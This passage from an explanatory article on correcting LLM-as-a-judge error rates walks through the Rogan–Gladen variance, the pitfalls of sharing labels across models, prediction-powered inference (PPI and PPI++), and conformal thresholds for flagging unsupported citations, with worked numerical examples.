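The corrected rate is less certain than the flagged rate, because the evaluator has estimated three quantities from limited samples. If n is the number of answers the judge scored, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

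[flagged rate × (1 − flagged rate) ÷ n
+ (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ number of labelled supported answers
+ (true rate)² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ number of labelled unsupported answers] ÷ J²

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, where the standard error is the square root of the variance. Lee and colleagues adjust the counts slightly to make the interval more accurate for small samples. In their simulations with 200 labelled answers, this interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while an interval based on the flagged rate alone almost never contained it.

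Suppose FaithJudge flagged 20% of 1,000 answers. Ignoring the judge's errors would give an interval of about 17.5% to 22.5%. Correcting for them lowers the rate to 10%, with an interval of about 2% to 17%. Having the judge score a million answers instead of 1,000 would barely narrow the corrected interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's specificity on only 203 supported summaries.

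Labelling more supported answers therefore helps when the true rate is low. With 462 supported and 137 unsupported answers, the same total of 599, the margin would shrink from about 7 points to 5.6. A random sample from a system with a low rate contains mostly supported answers anyway. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first and using the results to decide how many answers of each kind to label.

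The correction is unstable for poor judges because it divides by J. If J is 0.7, a one-point error in the flagged rate moves the corrected rate by 1.4 points. If J is 0.1, the same error moves it by 10 points. The GLM judge that caught none of Nemotron's nine faulty texts had a specificity of 98%, so its J was about −0.02. Its verdicts contained almost no information about which texts were faulty, so no formula can recover a rate from them.

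Even with a reasonable judge, the human labels alone may give a better estimate. If people labelled a random sample of 599 answers and found that 10% were unsupported, the margin would be about 2.4 points, much smaller than with the corrected judge. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 93% on both to beat human labels alone at a true rate of 10%, even if it can score an unlimited number of answers. At a true rate of 5%, it needs about 96%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, beat human labels. GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

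### Sharing one set of labels between models

Labelling answers from every model is expensive, so an evaluator may want to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and use them for all the models. This works if the judge has the same error rates on each model's answers. Lee and colleagues assume this for most of their analysis. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when the assumption is false.

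Suppose the true rate is 10% for model A and 12% for model B. The judge's specificity is 90% for both, but its sensitivity is 80% on A's errors and only 40% on B's, which are subtler.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 12% |
| Flagged rate | 17% | 13.6% |
| Corrected with A's labels | 10% | 5.1% |
| Corrected with each model's own labels | 10% | 12% |

The flagged rates already rank the models in the wrong order. Correcting both rates with A's labels makes this worse, because it divides the 3.4-point gap by a J of 0.7, which widens it to 4.9 points. More answers would narrow the interval around this wrong result. The judge performed differently on T5 and Nemotron, which suggests that such cases are realistic.

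Fiedler found a similar reversal with real models. Two judges marked the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, so the errors were factual mistakes rather than unfaithfulness to a source. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the uncorrected scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. Correcting each model with its own labels gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

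To find such problems, Fiedler recommends calculating J for each model and the difference between them, ΔJ, with an interval. For the biology questions, J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and the interval for ΔJ excluded zero. But an interval that includes zero does not by itself justify using the same correction for both models. In mathematics, the interval for ΔJ included zero and the models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval of 3 to 16.

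Checking ΔJ requires labelled answers from both models, so sharing labels saves much less work. Sharing makes the most sense when an evaluator has already found that a judge behaves consistently across a group of similar models.

### Using the labels more efficiently

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same human labels in a different way. Instead of estimating sensitivity and specificity, it measures how far the judge's flagged rate is from the human rate in the labelled sample, then subtracts that difference from the flagged rate for all the other answers:

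PPI estimate = flagged rate in the unlabelled answers − (flagged rate in the labelled sample − human rate in the labelled sample)

Suppose a judge flags 20% of 10,000 unlabelled answers as unsupported. In a random sample of 500 labelled answers, the judge flags 21%, while people mark 10.4% as unsupported. The judge's rate is 10.6 points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 20 − 10.6 = 9.4%.

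A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and uses the judge to adjust it:

PPI++ estimate = human rate + λ × (flagged rate in the unlabelled answers − flagged rate in the labelled sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate is the human rate. If λ is 1, the formula is the same as PPI. For a judge like FaithJudge, λ would be about 0.36 here, and the estimate would be 10.4 + 0.36 × (20 − 21) ≈ 10.0%.

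*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI gives narrower intervals than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best λ does at least as well as PPI. The table applies its variance formulas to the example above, with a true rate of 10%.

| Method | Margin with FaithJudge's 81% sensitivity and 87% specificity | Margin with 95% for both |
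|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±2.6 points | ±2.6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±4.6 points | ±2.3 points |
| PPI | ±3.2 points | ±2.0 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.3 points | ±1.7 points |

With the weaker judge, Rogan–Gladen and PPI both do worse than ignoring the judge. PPI++ does slightly better than ignoring it, an improvement equivalent to about 160 extra human labels. With the stronger judge, the improvement from PPI++ is equivalent to about 680 extra labels.

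Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, using a random tenth of the votes (roughly 40 to 50) as the labelled sample. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. Rogan–Gladen does worst with poor judges, and the judges in this test were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

PPI and PPI++ need a labelled sample drawn at random from the same population as the other answers. Lee and colleagues show that PPI becomes biased if errors are more or less common in the labelled sample than in the answers being scored. Rogan–Gladen still works despite that difference if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, so it is better suited to an old labelled set or one that deliberately includes extra errors. For a new comparison between models, PPI++ with a fresh random sample from each model is usually the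 better choice. PPI++ can still fail with a very poor judge. On Fiedler's biology questions, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

### Choosing a threshold that catches most errors

A corrected rate estimates how many citations are unsupported but does not identify them. Someone who wants to review the doubtful citations in a report needs a cut-off for the verifier's score. Goo and colleagues choose this cut-off with a method called conformal prediction, in a tool they call a guard.

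The guard starts with a calibration set of citations that people have labelled as unsupported. The verifier gives each one a score, where a higher score means that the source seems more likely to support the claim. If the set has n citations and the user is willing to miss a share α of bad ones, the rule is:

1. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
2. Calculate k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.
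3. Use the kth lowest score as the threshold, and flag every citation that scores at or below it.

With 99 calibration citations and a tolerance of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If a new unsupported citation comes from the same population as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90 and getting flagged. Tied scores can only raise that chance.

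This holds for any verifier, because a bad one only raises the threshold and produces more false alarms. The n + 1 matters when the calibration set is small. With 25 calibration citations and a target of 90%, Goo and colleagues' rule caught 92% of unsupported citations on average, while a threshold set at the ordinary 90th percentile caught 85%. With 200 citations, the two were almost the same. With fewer than nine citations, no score in the set is high enough to guarantee 90%.

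The guarantee covers only the share of unsupported citations that the guard flags. It doesn't limit how many good citations the guard also flags, and it doesn't cover whether the claims are true. It also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. The threshold from a single set of 99 citations will usually catch between about 83% and 95% of new unsupported citations.

After flagging a citation, the guard looks for another supplied passage that supports the claim. If it finds none, it marks the citation as unverified and leaves the sentence for a person to review.

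The guarantee fails if new errors are harder to detect than the ones in the calibration set. Goo and colleagues calibrated the guard on questions about research papers, pairing each answer with an unrelated passage from the same paper. These mismatches were easy to spot, and the verifier gave them an average score of 0.20. The researchers then tested the guard on 71 claims from SciFact that people had labelled as unsupported. Here the passage was on the right topic but contradicted the claim, and the average score was 0.50. A threshold set to catch 90% of errors caught 37% of these, and one set to catch 98% caught 61%.

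Recalibrating on the harder claims restored the 90% catch rate, but the new threshold flagged about 46% of the citations in the AI-written answers, whereas the original had flagged between 2.5% and 6%, depending on the system. Goo and colleagues regard the SciFact claims as close to a worst case, so the right threshold for ordinary use probably lies between the original and the new one.

They advise anyone using the guard to label at least 200 flagged citations from their own system and recalculate the threshold. The calibration set must contain only unsupported citations. If 5% of a system's citations are unsupported, finding 200 of them in a random sample means reading about 4,000 citations. Labelling only flagged citations is quicker, but it leaves out the unsupported citations that scored too high to be flagged. Those errors are the hardest to detect, so the new threshold would be too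 low to catch as many unsupported citations as promised.
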